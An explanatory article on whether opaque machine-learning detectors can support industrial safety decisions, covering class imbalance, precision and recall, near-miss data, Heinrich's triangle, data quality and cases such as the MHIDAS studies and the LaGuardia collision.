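# Opaque machine-learning detectors in safety monitoring: can they support safety decisions when their reasoning is hidden and their data are poor?

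## What do machine-learning safety detectors do, and why are they hard to inspect?

A machine-learning safety detector is a model that turns operational data or written reports into a flag, score or category meant to inform a safety decision. Airlines, chemical plants, offshore operators, railways, nuclear sites and hospitals have taken an interest in these detectors. An algorithm derives the model's rules from past data, instead of developers writing them. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that people cannot follow how an input leads to an output well enough to check it. The data are often poor too, because serious accidents are rare and safety records have gaps. Both problems make it hard to judge how far a safety decision can rely on a detector.

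### One plant, three uses

An imaginary chemical plant makes ethylene oxide, a flammable and toxic gas, by passing ethylene and oxygen over a catalyst. The gas is a hazard, or possible source of harm, and so is the heat of the reaction if it builds up faster than the coolant removes it. The operator uses safety barriers, which are equipment, procedures or human tasks that prevent an accident or limit its harm. *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025), written by employees of the Norwegian energy company Equinor, describes the company's approach to barriers. Some are technical, such as a valve that cuts off the gas supply, and others are operational, meaning safety-critical tasks that people perform. Equinor draws them in a "bow-tie" diagram, with an unwanted event such as a gas leak at the knot, preventive barriers to the left and barriers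 that contain the damage to the right.

The plant's instruments log temperatures, pressures and flows all day, technicians record their tests of the shutdown valves, and workers write a report when something goes wrong or nearly does.

A detector can search instrument data for hazards that nobody has listed. Suppose that after every short stoppage, one part of the reactor warms up while the oxygen flow lags behind. *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning* (2026) explains that a plant's ordinary alarms go off when a single variable reaches a preset limit. If every reading stays within its own limit, no alarm sounds. A model that takes in all the readings together might flag the combination, and engineers could then decide whether it is a new hazard.

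A second use is to judge whether a barrier still works. A shutdown valve may sit open for months, and the operator needs to know whether it would close in time. A detector can combine air pressure in the valve's actuator, closing times from past tests and maintenance history into a score. Ringstad and colleagues distinguish this kind of monitoring from an AI application that shuts down equipment by itself, which would itself be a barrier.

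Detectors can also sort written reports by equipment, type of failure and phase of operation. Some reports describe a precursor, a recorded event or condition that can come before an accident, such as a near miss or a small leak. After a serious event, the operator holds an incident investigation to establish what happened, why the barriers did not stop it and how to prevent a repeat. Investigators want to find earlier reports with the same features among the many thousands a large company may hold. A single sluggish valve might appear as a strange pressure pattern at restart, a high failure score and a line in a technician's report from the year before.

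Airlines do something similar on a larger scale. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Aviation Safety and Efficiency*, a paper for the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, describes a shared safety-data programme that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the American aviation industry launched in 2007. The programme pools flight-operations data with voluntary safety reports, according to a second ICAO paper. The FAA also uses a commercial data platform, Palantir's Foundry. FOD News, citing a Politico investigation, reported that the FAA banned parallel landings at San Francisco in April 2026 after the platform flagged a cluster of collision-avoidance alerts linked to wrongly applied landing procedures. The alerts came from long-established cockpit equipment, and the platform picked out the cluster.

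### How engineers build a detector

The most familiar kind of detector is a classifier, which learns from labelled events. To predict which valves will fail their next test, engineers gather the records of past tests and, for each one, some earlier measurements: actuator pressure, last closing time, months since maintenance. The recorded result, "failed" or "did not fail", is the label. A very simple classifier multiplies each measurement *x* by a weight *w*, adds a constant *b*, and squeezes the sum into a score *s* between 0 and 1:

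*s* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *b*))

Training starts from arbitrary weights and changes them in small steps to bring the scores closer to the labels. A common measure of the gap is −ln *s* for a valve that failed and −ln(1 − *s*) for one that did not, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A failed valve adds 4.6 to the total if its score was 0.01, compared with 0.1 if its score was 0.9. A neural network links thousands or millions of similar units in layers, with each layer feeding the next, and can capture combinations of measurements that a single weighted sum cannot.

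Engineers then test the model on records they kept out of training. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the safety consultancy Adelard for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, distinguishes validation data, which developers use to check progress during training, from test data, which are completely independent. It adds that training data should match the intended task in both the types of case they contain and how common each type is.

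Labelled failures are scarce. Ringstad and colleagues note that there are plenty of data on normal operation but few on incidents, which is the main attraction of anomaly detection. To build such a detector, engineers choose a period when the plant ran normally and train a model to predict each reading from the others. In service, the system compares the predicted readings with the real ones and raises an alarm when the error exceeds a limit. If the engineers set that limit so that only one normal reading in a thousand exceeds it, and the system checks once a minute, a healthy plant would still produce about 1.4 alarms a day.

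An alarm of this kind means only that the data differ from the training period. A recalibrated sensor can trigger it as easily as a developing leak. Missed faults are a worse problem. If the valve was already sluggish during the "normal" period, the model treats sluggishness as normal.

For text, engineers usually start from a language model that a developer has already trained on a great deal of general writing. The model converts a passage into a long list of numbers, a vector, such that passages with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. Engineers can train it further on labelled reports, which makes it a classifier of the kind above, or write an instruction asking it to choose a category. They can also simply compare vectors. Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, did this with 247 short descriptions of industrial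 AI use collected for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator. They wrote a description of each category, turned categories and entries into vectors with the same model, and measured the angle between them:

similarity = cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each entry went into the category it was most similar to, or into "Other" if no similarity passed 0.3. On a sample of 100 entries, the method was right 84% of the time with four broad categories and 87% with twelve narrower ones, plus or minus about seven percentage points. Most of the errors involved entries that described several uses of AI, so their vectors weren't close to any category and they ended up in "Other". Incident reports could easily cause the same problem, since one report may mention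 a stuck valve, a misread gauge and a tired operator.

### From a score to an alarm

All three kinds of detector produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold score above which the detector raises an alarm. Suppose engineers set the threshold at 0.7, the plant's valve classifier scores 1,000 valves shortly before their tests, and 20 of the valves then fail. The invented counts below show one possible result.

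| | Valve failed its test | Valve passed its test |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 15 true positives | 15 false positives |
| **No alarm** | 5 false negatives | 965 true negatives |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 15 out of 30, or 50%. Recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Raising one usually lowers the other. If the engineers lower the threshold to 0.5, the detector might flag 18 of the 20 bad valves along with 72 good ones. Recall rises to 90% and precision falls to 20%. Technicians then have to inspect 90 valves instead of 30 to find three more faults. Whether that is worthwhile depends on two things outside the model: what a missed valve could cause, and how many inspections the plant can carry out before people stop taking the alarms seriously.

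Accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector gets right, is less informative. The detector in the table has an accuracy of 98%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would also score 98%, because so few valves fail.

### Where the opacity comes from

An engineer can inspect the three-weight valve classifier by reading its weights. If the weight on closing time is large and positive, slower valves get higher scores, and she can ask whether that makes sense. A network with millions of weights is too large to inspect this way, but size is only one reason why a plant's staff may be unable to see how their detector works. In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, explains each of them.

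Companies may keep a model's workings, training data and training method secret. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *An end to end view of AI safety* reports that buyers often lack the information for a meaningful risk assessment, partly because systems are proprietary and the origin of the training data is unclear. Even with full access to a model, users may lack the technical knowledge to understand it. Burrell's remaining source of opacity is machine learning itself, which optimises over many dimensions at once in a way that does not fit what she calls "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

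The division is useful because different forms of opacity call for different remedies, an argument that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) attributes to Burrell. The ethylene oxide plant could write access to the model into its purchase contract, and it could train its engineers or hire new ones, but neither step would solve the problem of a large network's scale. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that people competent to understand a model in principle may still be unable to do so in practice, because it has too many connections and weights to examine.

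*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites the philosopher Anders Søgaard's distinction between not knowing why a network gives a certain output for a certain input and not knowing why training gave its weights the values they have. An investigator would want both explanations. If a valve stuck and the detector had raised no alarm, the first would identify the readings that kept the score low. The second would help show whether training on bad maintenance records had left the model unresponsive to the warning signs.

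Engineers can avoid some of this by choosing a model that people can read. *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes* takes this approach to ethylene oxidation, using a learning method based on formal logic. Another proposal is to keep the opaque model and use a separate method to explain its outputs afterwards.

### Why the usual assurance methods do not carry over

Marsden and Steyer (2025), in *AI and safety management*, a report for the French industrial safety foundation FonCSI, conclude that the techniques safety engineers have long used to check software are not applicable to machine-learning systems. They give three reasons: large neural networks are opaque because of how they are built, they are nondeterministic, and they can keep learning as new data come in.

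Opacity prevents a kind of checking that is possible with conventional programs, such as one that closes a valve when pressure exceeds 20 bar. Engineers write down that requirement, and a reviewer can check the code against it line by line. A tester tries 19.9 and 20.1 bar. Because the reviewer has seen that the program only compares two numbers, these two tests give good reason to expect the right behaviour at 25 bar as well.

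The valve classifier, by contrast, has no document specifying what every failing valve looks like in the data. If engineers could write one, they would have little need for machine learning. A reviewer also cannot inspect a large network and conclude that it will treat an untested case like the tested cases on either side of it. Adelard describes the same problems in nuclear applications, saying that current AI systems generally lack a specification of expected behaviour and reach their outputs by an opaque process, which makes hazard analysis very difficult and limits what testing can achieve.

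The other two reasons, nondeterminism and learning from new data, depend more on how an operator sets up the system. Nondeterminism means that the same starting point can lead to different results. When Chambers and colleagues first tried to let an algorithm group their 247 entries without preset categories, it sometimes produced a single group and treated everything else as outliers, depending on the random numbers it started from. A finished classifier with fixed weights, however, will normally give the same score to the same readings every time. An operator can also let a model keep learning from new data in service, or freeze it before deployment. Adelard assumes frozen models for most of its analysis because anyone vouching for a self-updating one would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which the consultancy thinks is infeasible in most cases.

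So a careful operator can remove much of the second and third difficulties, but the first remains for any large network. Engineers can still use the usual methods to check the ordinary software around the model, such as the code that collects sensor readings and displays alarms, so "not applicable" is also too sweeping for that software.

### What industry reports about its own use

The HSE research gives some idea of how widely these tools are used. Chambers and colleagues collected examples from HSE staff and from an anonymous online survey, distributed mainly through LinkedIn between August and November 2024. After removing duplicates, wish lists and other invalid entries, they had 247 uses of AI in 14 sectors, 150 of them from the survey. Logistics and transport, construction, and manufacturing had the most uses.

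Drafting health and safety documents, such as risk assessments, was by far the most common use, at 25.1% of entries. Computer vision, such as cameras that check for protective equipment, made up 10.1%, and driver monitoring 9.3%. Predictive maintenance made up only 3.6% (about nine entries) and incident analysis 3.2% (about eight). These shares are rough because they come from the vector method with its 0.3 threshold, which left about a third of all entries in "Other" when the team used the broad categories.

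Respondents gave "don't know" as the type of technology in 23.5% of the computer vision entries. The researchers suggest that firms often buy complete camera systems without realising that they contain a neural network, so the systems are opaque to these users even before anyone tries to interpret the network's weights.

Respondents worried that staff would rely too much on AI, become less vigilant and lose their skills, and that operators who received frequent warnings would start to ignore the ones that matter. They also feared that systems would overlook hazards or underestimate risks, that flawed or incomplete training data would lead to unreliable decisions, and that models would respond badly to situations outside their training. Some expected the "black box" problem to make it harder to investigate accidents and validate systems. Other concerns were cyberattacks, privacy and stress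 from constant monitoring. The paper groups these risks by type but does not count how many people named each, so it does not show which ones industry considers most serious.

Firms reported using controls including human approval of safety-critical outputs and parallel safety systems without AI. Ringstad and colleagues are wary of human approval. They think current approaches to AI risk rely too heavily on people as the final barrier and take for granted that meaningful human control is feasible.

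The HSE survey has obvious weaknesses. The respondents chose themselves and described their own systems, and their knowledge of AI varied widely. The team had no time to pilot the questions. HSE's list of sectors leaves out civil aviation and nuclear power, which have their own regulators in Britain. The authors call the result an indicative snapshot and warn that fast adoption may already have made parts of it out of date, which is more likely now that the survey has been closed for two years. The survey is better evidence of what kinds of use and worry exist than of how common they are. Respondents cited the quality and availability of data most often as a difficulty in putting AI to work.

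## Can a detector learn to foresee accidents that almost never happen?

Records of major accidents are the scarcest data of all. A chemical plant may run for decades without a fatal release, so a detector trained only on that plant's history would have no example to learn from. Nicola Paltrinieri, a safety engineer at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, instead used an international database of past accidents and describes the results in a chapter of *Safety in the Digital Age*, edited by Le Coze and Antonsen (2023).

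### The MHIDAS experiment

HSE and the UK Atomic Energy Authority launched the database, the Major Hazard Incident Data Service (MHIDAS), in 1986. Paltrinieri used about 8,972 events involving hazardous materials, dated 1916 to 1992. Each record lists features such as the substance, the type of event, the part of the plant where it began and its causes. Nakhal Akel, Patriarca and colleagues explain in *Investigating Occupational and Operational Industrial Safety Data* that MHIDAS has one record for each substance involved. There may therefore be fewer separate accidents than records.

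Paltrinieri compared a linear model, which adds up weighted features, with a deep neural network. Both were trained on part of the data and then tested on the rest, to see how well they recognised events that killed nobody, 1 to 10 people, or 10 to 100 people.

| Deaths | Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Linear | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
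| None | Network | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 1–10 | Linear | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1–10 | Network | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 10–100 | Linear | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 10–100 | Network | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

Both models have their highest accuracy when predicting the deadliest releases, although neither identified any of them. Such releases make up about 1% of the records so, as with the valves, a model that never predicts one is right 99% of the time. Engineers call this problem class imbalance. Training rewards low scores for every record. Under the penalty described earlier, a model that gives every record a score of 0.01 has an average penalty of only 0.056, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives every record 0.5. A model can only justify a score above the usual threshold of 0.5 if it finds a combination of features for which deadly releases outnumber all the others.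 With roughly 90 deadly records spread over many substances and types of equipment, there may be no such combination.

A model with zero recall at one threshold may still have learned something, since it might give deadly releases slightly higher scores than the rest. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it summarizes how well the model ranks deadly releases above the others. If a model ranked the records at random, about 1% of its alarms would be correct at any threshold, and the area would be about 0.01. The network's area of 0.01 is no better than chance. The linear model's 0.06 is six times higher, but this is weak evidence that it learned anything. If Paltrinieri held back a fifth of the records at random, the test contained about 18 deadly releases, and a model could reach 0.06 by ranking one of them first and the others at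 random.

The network also used default settings, with the numbers of layers and nodes suggested in a software tutorial. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of what a well-tuned network could do.

Tamascelli, Solini and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from major accidents*, studied the same database more fully, with 7,100 events for training and 1,872 for evaluation. At a threshold of 0.5, one of their networks detected only 3% of the accidents that killed 1 to 10 people. Lowering the threshold to 0.011 raised this to 91% without any extra data. Precision was then 29%, so the network flagged about three events for every one that was actually fatal. However, the team describes only a training set and an evaluation set, so it seems to have chosen the threshold on the same events it used to measure the result. If so, the result overstates how well the network would perform on new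 accidents.

The model missed some accidents because the records did not distinguish them from harmless ones. Two crude oil pipeline leaks had nearly the same description and both killed people, but the model recognised only the one that caught fire. Its training data included 112 continuous crude oil releases that did not ignite, of which only two were fatal, both caused by sabotage.

The models in both studies estimate how bad a known release was, so neither study tests foresight in the ordinary sense. Every event in MHIDAS is an incident that had already happened, and the inputs that Tamascelli and colleagues used include the ignition source and the number of people evacuated. A detector monitoring a plant would have to distinguish the hours before a release from years of operation without one.

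### What rarity does to an accurate detector

Suppose a detector scores 100,000 hourly records, a little over 11 years of operation, and 10 of those hours contain a real precursor to a major accident. The detector has 99% recall and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal hours. On average, it catches 9.9 of the 10 precursors and raises about 1,000 false alarms in the other 99,990 hours, so only about one alarm in a hundred is correct.

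In general, if *r* is the recall, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the base rate, meaning the share of all records in which a precursor is present:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The next table shows the effect of changing the threshold and then the base rate. The recall and false-alarm figures for the higher thresholds are invented, because the real trade-off depends on the model.

| Case | Precursors | Recall | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
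|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 99% | 1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Higher threshold | 10 | 80% | 0.1% | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| Much higher threshold | 10 | 50% | 0.01% | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Rarer precursors | 1 | 99% | 1% | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Commoner precursors | 1,000 | 99% | 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% |

For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the base rate. With 10 precursors in 100,000 hours, that is roughly one false alarm per 10,000 normal hours. Adjusting the threshold can achieve this rate only by lowering recall, and in this example the detector would miss half of the precursors.

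A detector with low precision can still be useful. A thousand false alarms in 11 years is one every four days, which a control room could handle if each took ten minutes to check, but not if each shut down the reactor. The number of detectors also matters, since a site with 200 of them would get about two false alarms an hour.

The row for the more common precursor shows why published results can be misleading. Researchers often test detectors on data in which the event is far more frequent than in service. If a detector has a precision of 50% at a base rate of 1%, its precision falls to 1% at a base rate of one in 10,000, even though its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same.

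### Getting more out of the same accidents

Engineers can try to correct the imbalance during training, for example by multiplying the penalty for errors on deadly accidents by 99, so that the deadly 1% of records counts as much as everything else. If a model would otherwise have estimated a risk *p* correctly, its score becomes 99*p* / (99*p* + 1 − *p*), and a record with an average risk of 1% scores 0.5 instead of 0.01. The records stay in the same order, so for such a model reweighting has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01. Reweighting can change what a less accurate model learns, for better or worse. Reweighting also depends on the few recorded accidents resembling future ones, and it magnifies their oddities, since one deadly record with a wrong cause now counts as much as 99 ordinary records.

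Another method, SMOTE, adds artificial examples. It takes two similar rare cases, **x**₁ and **x**₂, and creates a new one somewhere on the line between them:

**x**ₙₑ𝓌 = **x**₁ + λ(**x**₂ − **x**₁), with λ between 0 and 1

SMOTE adds the assumption that a case between two accidents would also be an accident. This may be reasonable for temperatures and pressures, but not for categories such as pipeline and warehouse, which have no midpoint. In a doctoral thesis on highway incidents, Bortey (2025) found that SMOTE combined with a support vector machine, a kind of classifier, gave the best predictions of incident type, risk level and injured body part. Randomly deleting common cases to balance the data worked worst, perhaps because it throws information away. These results favour SMOTE where there are enough incidents to compare, but they do not show that it can infer the features of a disaster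 from a handful of examples.

### Borrowing accidents from simulators and other plants

Engineers can simulate as many accidents as they have time to run. Tamascelli (2024), in *Development of Data-Driven Methods for Dynamic Risk Management in the Chemical Industry*, used a simplified physical model to simulate many storage tanks exposed to fire, then trained a network to predict how long each tank would last. The inputs included the tank's dimensions, the heat reaching it, and how soon and how well protective measures worked. The typical error was 1.66 seconds for unprotected tanks, which lasted 269 seconds on average, and 71 seconds for protected tanks, which lasted 645 seconds on average.

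The network therefore reproduced the simulator very well for unprotected tanks and less well when barriers were included. Its accuracy on a real tank depends on the simulator, as does the range of accidents it can learn, because engineers can only simulate scenarios they have thought of. The physics of tank fires is understood well enough to make simulation a promising remedy, but it is much less promising for an accident that starts with a confused shift handover.

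In a position paper reported by ISHN, DNV GL, which certifies ships and offshore installations, similarly recommends combining data-driven models with models of cause and effect. The company says major oil and gas incidents are too rare for data-driven models to capture on their own.

Companies could also pool their records, as airlines do in the safety-data programme described earlier. Pooling assumes that a leak at one plant means the same thing at another, and that both plants record it in the same way. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) reviewed an industry guide with four tiers of safety indicators, from clear-cut consequences to early warning signs. Only the top two tiers had standardized rates that allow comparison between companies, so the early warnings that a detector most needs are the hardest to pool.

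Even if all accident data were shared, the data set would be small. The Dutch database Storybuilder contains all the reportable accidents that authorities in the Netherlands investigated. Bellamy (2018), in *The use of the STORYBUILDER database*, counts 330 major-hazard losses of containment, such as leaks of dangerous substances, from 2004 to 2018. About 10% were serious enough for the European Union's accident reporting system, or some 33 in 15 years for the whole country. MHIDAS already pools accidents from around the world over most of a century, yet Paltrinieri got only about 90 deadly records from it. Pooling can help with leaks and failed valves, but published tests of whether it improves disaster prediction are hard to find.

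Transfer learning requires less of shared data. Engineers train a model on a broad set of accidents and then adapt it to a narrower task, assuming that some links between causes and consequences are the same in both. Tamascelli applied this to ammonia production accidents, starting from MHIDAS, and suggests it for hydrogen, for which accident data are still scarce. The earlier MHIDAS work shows why a broad model might need adapting. In its training set, 14 of the 137 ammonia events killed 1 to 10 people, compared with 29 of the 153 in the evaluation set. Two of the three models found only 4 of those 29. Tamascelli and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the two sets. An operator who moves a model to a new plant will usually face a similar difference, and may not notice it with few local accidents to test on.

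### Learning from near misses

The most natural source of extra data is the accidents that nearly happened. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a paper on predicting road crashes, notes that a large American study of everyday driving recorded only hundreds of crashes but thousands of near-crashes. It analyses the difference with Fisher information, a measure of how much data reveal about an unknown quantity. In the simplest case, estimating a probability *p* from *n* independent records:

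information = *n* / (*p*(1 − *p*)), relative error ≈ 1 / √(*np*)

Since *np* is the expected number of events, the relative error is about 32% with ten crashes and about 3% with a thousand near misses. But the 3% applies to the rate of near misses, and estimating the crash rate from that rate requires a further assumption about how near misses lead to crashes.

The paper proposes adding near misses to the training data whenever a model estimates that their probability of becoming a crash exceeds a threshold. This is somewhat circular, because if the model underrates a type of crash, near misses of that type will never pass the threshold. The paper warns that a predictor can do well on substitute measures and still miss the extreme cases.

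A more formal route uses extreme-value statistics, which *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) applies to a road corridor. Analysts divide the observations into blocks, keep the worst near miss from each, and fit a curve to these worst cases. In a common version, *z* is the time left before a collision with its sign reversed, so that values closer to zero are more dangerous, and the curve gives the probability that a block's worst case stays below *z*:

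*G*(*z*) = exp{−[1 + ξ(*z* − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

Here μ sets the curve's position, σ its spread and ξ the shape of its tail. The estimated chance of a collision is 1 − *G*(0). This estimate is valid only if crashes lie on the same curve as near misses. The study found that near misses at intersections differ from those between intersections on the same road, and concluded that models should treat the two as separate safety domains.

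Near misses are relatively easy to measure on roads, because cameras can record how close two vehicles came. Even so, *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reports that many data sets can record ordinary encounters between road users, but far fewer have the precise, unbroken tracks of their movements needed to label near misses credibly. A chemical plant has no single measure like time to collision. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which covers the LHC particle accelerator, advises against treating near misses, equipment faults and other anomalies as equivalent, and adds that an event without damage may still reveal an inadequate safety margin.

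### Do minor events predict major ones?

Training a detector on near misses to foresee serious accidents assumes that the two have similar causes, an idea safety specialists have debated for decades. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich concluded from some 50,000 incidents that there were 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. He drew these ratios as a triangle, and later versions of the theory often added the claim about similar causes. If that claim is right, a detector trained on plentiful small events learns something about disasters.

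The best statistical support comes from a study of American mines. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) examined 27,466 mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether a mine's lesser incidents in one year predicted a fatal event there in the next. The figures below show how many times more likely a death became with each additional incident.

| One more of these in the previous year | Without adjustment | Adjusted for hours worked |
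|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Much of the raw effect comes from mine size, because a mine with more working hours has more incidents of every kind. The team thinks that adjusting for hours may also hide part of a real effect, so it treats the raw and adjusted columns as upper and lower bounds. Near misses have a small but significant effect in both. Total time lost is a stronger predictor. After adjustment, mines with more than 100 lost or restricted days were 2.69 times as likely to have a death the next year as mines with none.

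This is good evidence that incident records can help an inspectorate decide which mines to visit, but much weaker evidence that a detector could warn of a particular accident. If a mine's yearly chance of a fatal event is 1 in 500, multiplying it by 2.69 still leaves a 99.5% chance of a year without one.

The mining data also cast doubt on the idea that near misses and deaths have common causes. Roof falls account for 73% of near misses but only 9% of deaths, while powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors, accounts for 0.4% of near misses and 29% of deaths. Part of this contrast comes from the reporting rules. According to the list of reportable events in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018), mines must report an unplanned roof fall even if nobody is hurt, but not a truck that narrowly misses a worker. Whatever the true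 causes of death, a detector trained on these near misses would learn a lot about roof falls but almost nothing about trucks.

Other research is divided on whether minor and severe events have the same causes. Yorio and Moore cite studies on both sides, as well as healthcare research that found no fixed ratio of minor to severe events.

Critics of the triangle often point to BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. According to CBS News, the panel that investigated BP's safety management found that the company had greatly reduced personal injuries and wrongly taken this as a sign that its processes were safe. A Department of Energy (2007) summary of the panel's findings says that the injury figures created "a false sense of confidence".

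National figures seem to show the same pattern, but they are a weaker objection than Texas City, where the mechanisms really were different. EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle* reports that the rate of recordable injuries in the United States fell from 8.5 to 3.0 per 200,000 working hours between 1993 and 2016, while deaths reached an eight-year high of 5,190. This compares a rate with a count, and a count can rise simply because more people are working.

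The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. The mining results concern whether a site with many incidents is more likely to have a death, which can be true because poor management makes many things go wrong. Texas City shows that reducing one kind of incident need not reduce another. A detector meant to foresee an explosion needs training data on incidents that share a mechanism with explosions. At the ethylene oxide plant, that would include a shutdown valve closing too slowly in a test but not a sprained ankle on the stairs.

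The French industrial safety institute ICSI (2020) similarly warns that a lower incident rate does not guarantee protection against the worst accidents, and advises companies to concentrate on serious incidents and those that could easily have become serious. Focusing on these incidents makes the precursor assumption much more believable, but it requires people to judge which incidents qualify and discards most of the extra data. The Dutch database has more than 30,000 occupational accidents from 1998 to 2014, about 90 times its number of major-hazard losses of containment.

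## What goes wrong when safety records are incomplete, biased or out of date?

Extra records improve a detector only if they are good enough for the decision it supports. Whether they are good enough, known as data adequacy, depends on the decision as much as on the data. Maintenance records that are fine for ordering spare parts may be far too rough for deciding whether to delay a shutdown valve's test by another month.

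### Six checks on the data

*Datakvalitet ved digitalisering i petroleumssektoren* (Myklebust, Onshus and colleagues, 2021), a study of data quality in Norway's petroleum industry, lists 22 data properties that can matter for safety, 20 of them from an existing guide. The table groups the main concerns for a detector into six checks and gives an example of how each could fail at the ethylene oxide plant.

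| Check | Question | Possible detector failure |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Do the data include every type of equipment, event and operating state that matters? | The records contain no restarts, so the detector misses faults that appear only then. |
| Accuracy | Do the recorded values match what happened? | A clock error makes a slow valve look fast, and its score stays low. |
| Consistent definitions | Does everyone use a category in the same way? | One shift records slow valves as "failed" and another as "passed", so the model learns which shift did the test. |
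| Representativeness | Do the cases occur in the same proportions as in service? | Most training records come from valves that technicians already suspected, so the model overrates the risk in the others. |
| Currency | Do the data describe the plant as it is now? | The plant has fitted faster valves, but the detector still treats the old closing times as healthy. |
| Traceability | Can someone follow a value back to its source and through every later change? | Engineers discover a bad batch of labels but cannot tell which ones the model learned from. |

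Traceability is easy to neglect because a detector can work well without it until something goes wrong. Explaining the model's output does not replace traceability. Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Safety Paradox*, a literature review for Lloyd's Register Foundation, that explainability at the point of use cannot make up for opacity earlier in a system's life. For example, an explanation might correctly attribute a valve's low score to a short closing time without revealing that a supplier's software had filled in a missing measurement with the average.

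### The LaGuardia collision

Inadequate data can also cause a detector that uses no machine learning to fail. On the night of 22 March 2026, a regional jet landing at New York's LaGuardia airport hit a fire truck on the runway, and both pilots died. The airport's conventional surface-surveillance system, ASDE-X, raised no alert. ASDE-X combines radar with signals from aircraft and vehicles to show controllers where everything is and alert them when it predicts a conflict.

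*Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains why there was no alert. The truck was one of seven vehicles responding to an emergency. None had a transponder, a device that transmits a vehicle's identity and position, so the system had to rely on radar. The vehicles were so close together that their radar targets kept merging and separating. The system displayed two targets instead of seven and could not establish a reliable track for any of the vehicles, so it could not predict that the truck and the aircraft would meet. Technicians had carried out the weekly maintenance the day before.

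ASDE-X also controls red lights that warn vehicles not to enter a runway, and these came on about 33 seconds before the collision. The lights depend on the position of the approaching aircraft, which the system was tracking well. The same data were adequate for the lights but not for the conflict alert, so an operator has to check whether the data are adequate for each function separately.

The missing alert was only one part of the accident. A controller cleared the truck to cross about 20 seconds before impact, then told it to stop. The truck drove past the red lights (Fortune, 2026). The FAA later found that two controllers had left work an hour early that night (ABC7 New York, *2 air traffic controllers left early on night of deadly LaGuardia plane*, 2026). Two days after the accident, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy did not yet know whether an alert could have prevented it (The Philadelphia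 Inquirer, 2026).

The gap in the data was known before the collision. In May 2025, ten months earlier, the FAA had urged airports with such systems to fit transponders to their vehicles. LaGuardia's emergency vehicles received them after the collision.

When a detector raises no alarm, its users may be unable to tell "no danger" from "not enough data to judge". A machine-learning detector can make this worse, because many models still produce a score after software has replaced missing readings with typical values. Engineers can add a separate check that withholds the score and displays "cannot assess" when the inputs are too poor, but operators then need another way to judge the hazard, often at a busy moment.

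### What studies of Norwegian petroleum data found

Norway's petroleum safety regulator, now called Havtil, has commissioned several studies of the industry's data. For one, Myklebust and colleagues reviewed documents and interviewed nine oil companies, rig companies and suppliers. They found no agreed vocabulary for data quality. Staff who ran control systems used different terms from staff who ran office systems, and one interviewee had seen temperature expressed in 19 ways.

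At some companies, clocks drifted by several seconds, data queued before transmission, and some values arrived late or without a time stamp. A few seconds can matter for a shutdown valve. A Norwegian standard cited in the study gives 15 seconds as a typical closing time for valves of up to eight inches. Suppose a plant uses 15 seconds as its limit, and the clock that logs the closure runs three seconds behind the one that logs the command to close. A valve that took 17 seconds would appear to have taken 14, and the model would learn from a failed valve labelled "passed".

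Most of the operating companies expected their suppliers to have already cleaned the data by removing or changing values that looked wrong, incomplete or duplicated. Cleaning can help a detector, but a supplier who deletes an odd pressure spike may be deleting the first sign of a fault. The study did not examine machine learning, and no interviewee described an actual incident caused by bad data, so it is evidence of weaknesses that could mislead a detector, but not of how often they do harm.

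*Technical Language Processing for Efficient Classification of Failure Events* (Ottermo, Håbrekke and colleagues, 2021) cites an internal study of one Norwegian offshore facility over six months. In more than half of the failure notifications, the failure mode (how the equipment failed) was "other" or "unknown". Technicians did not always know what the available categories meant, so the most useful information was often in the free text.

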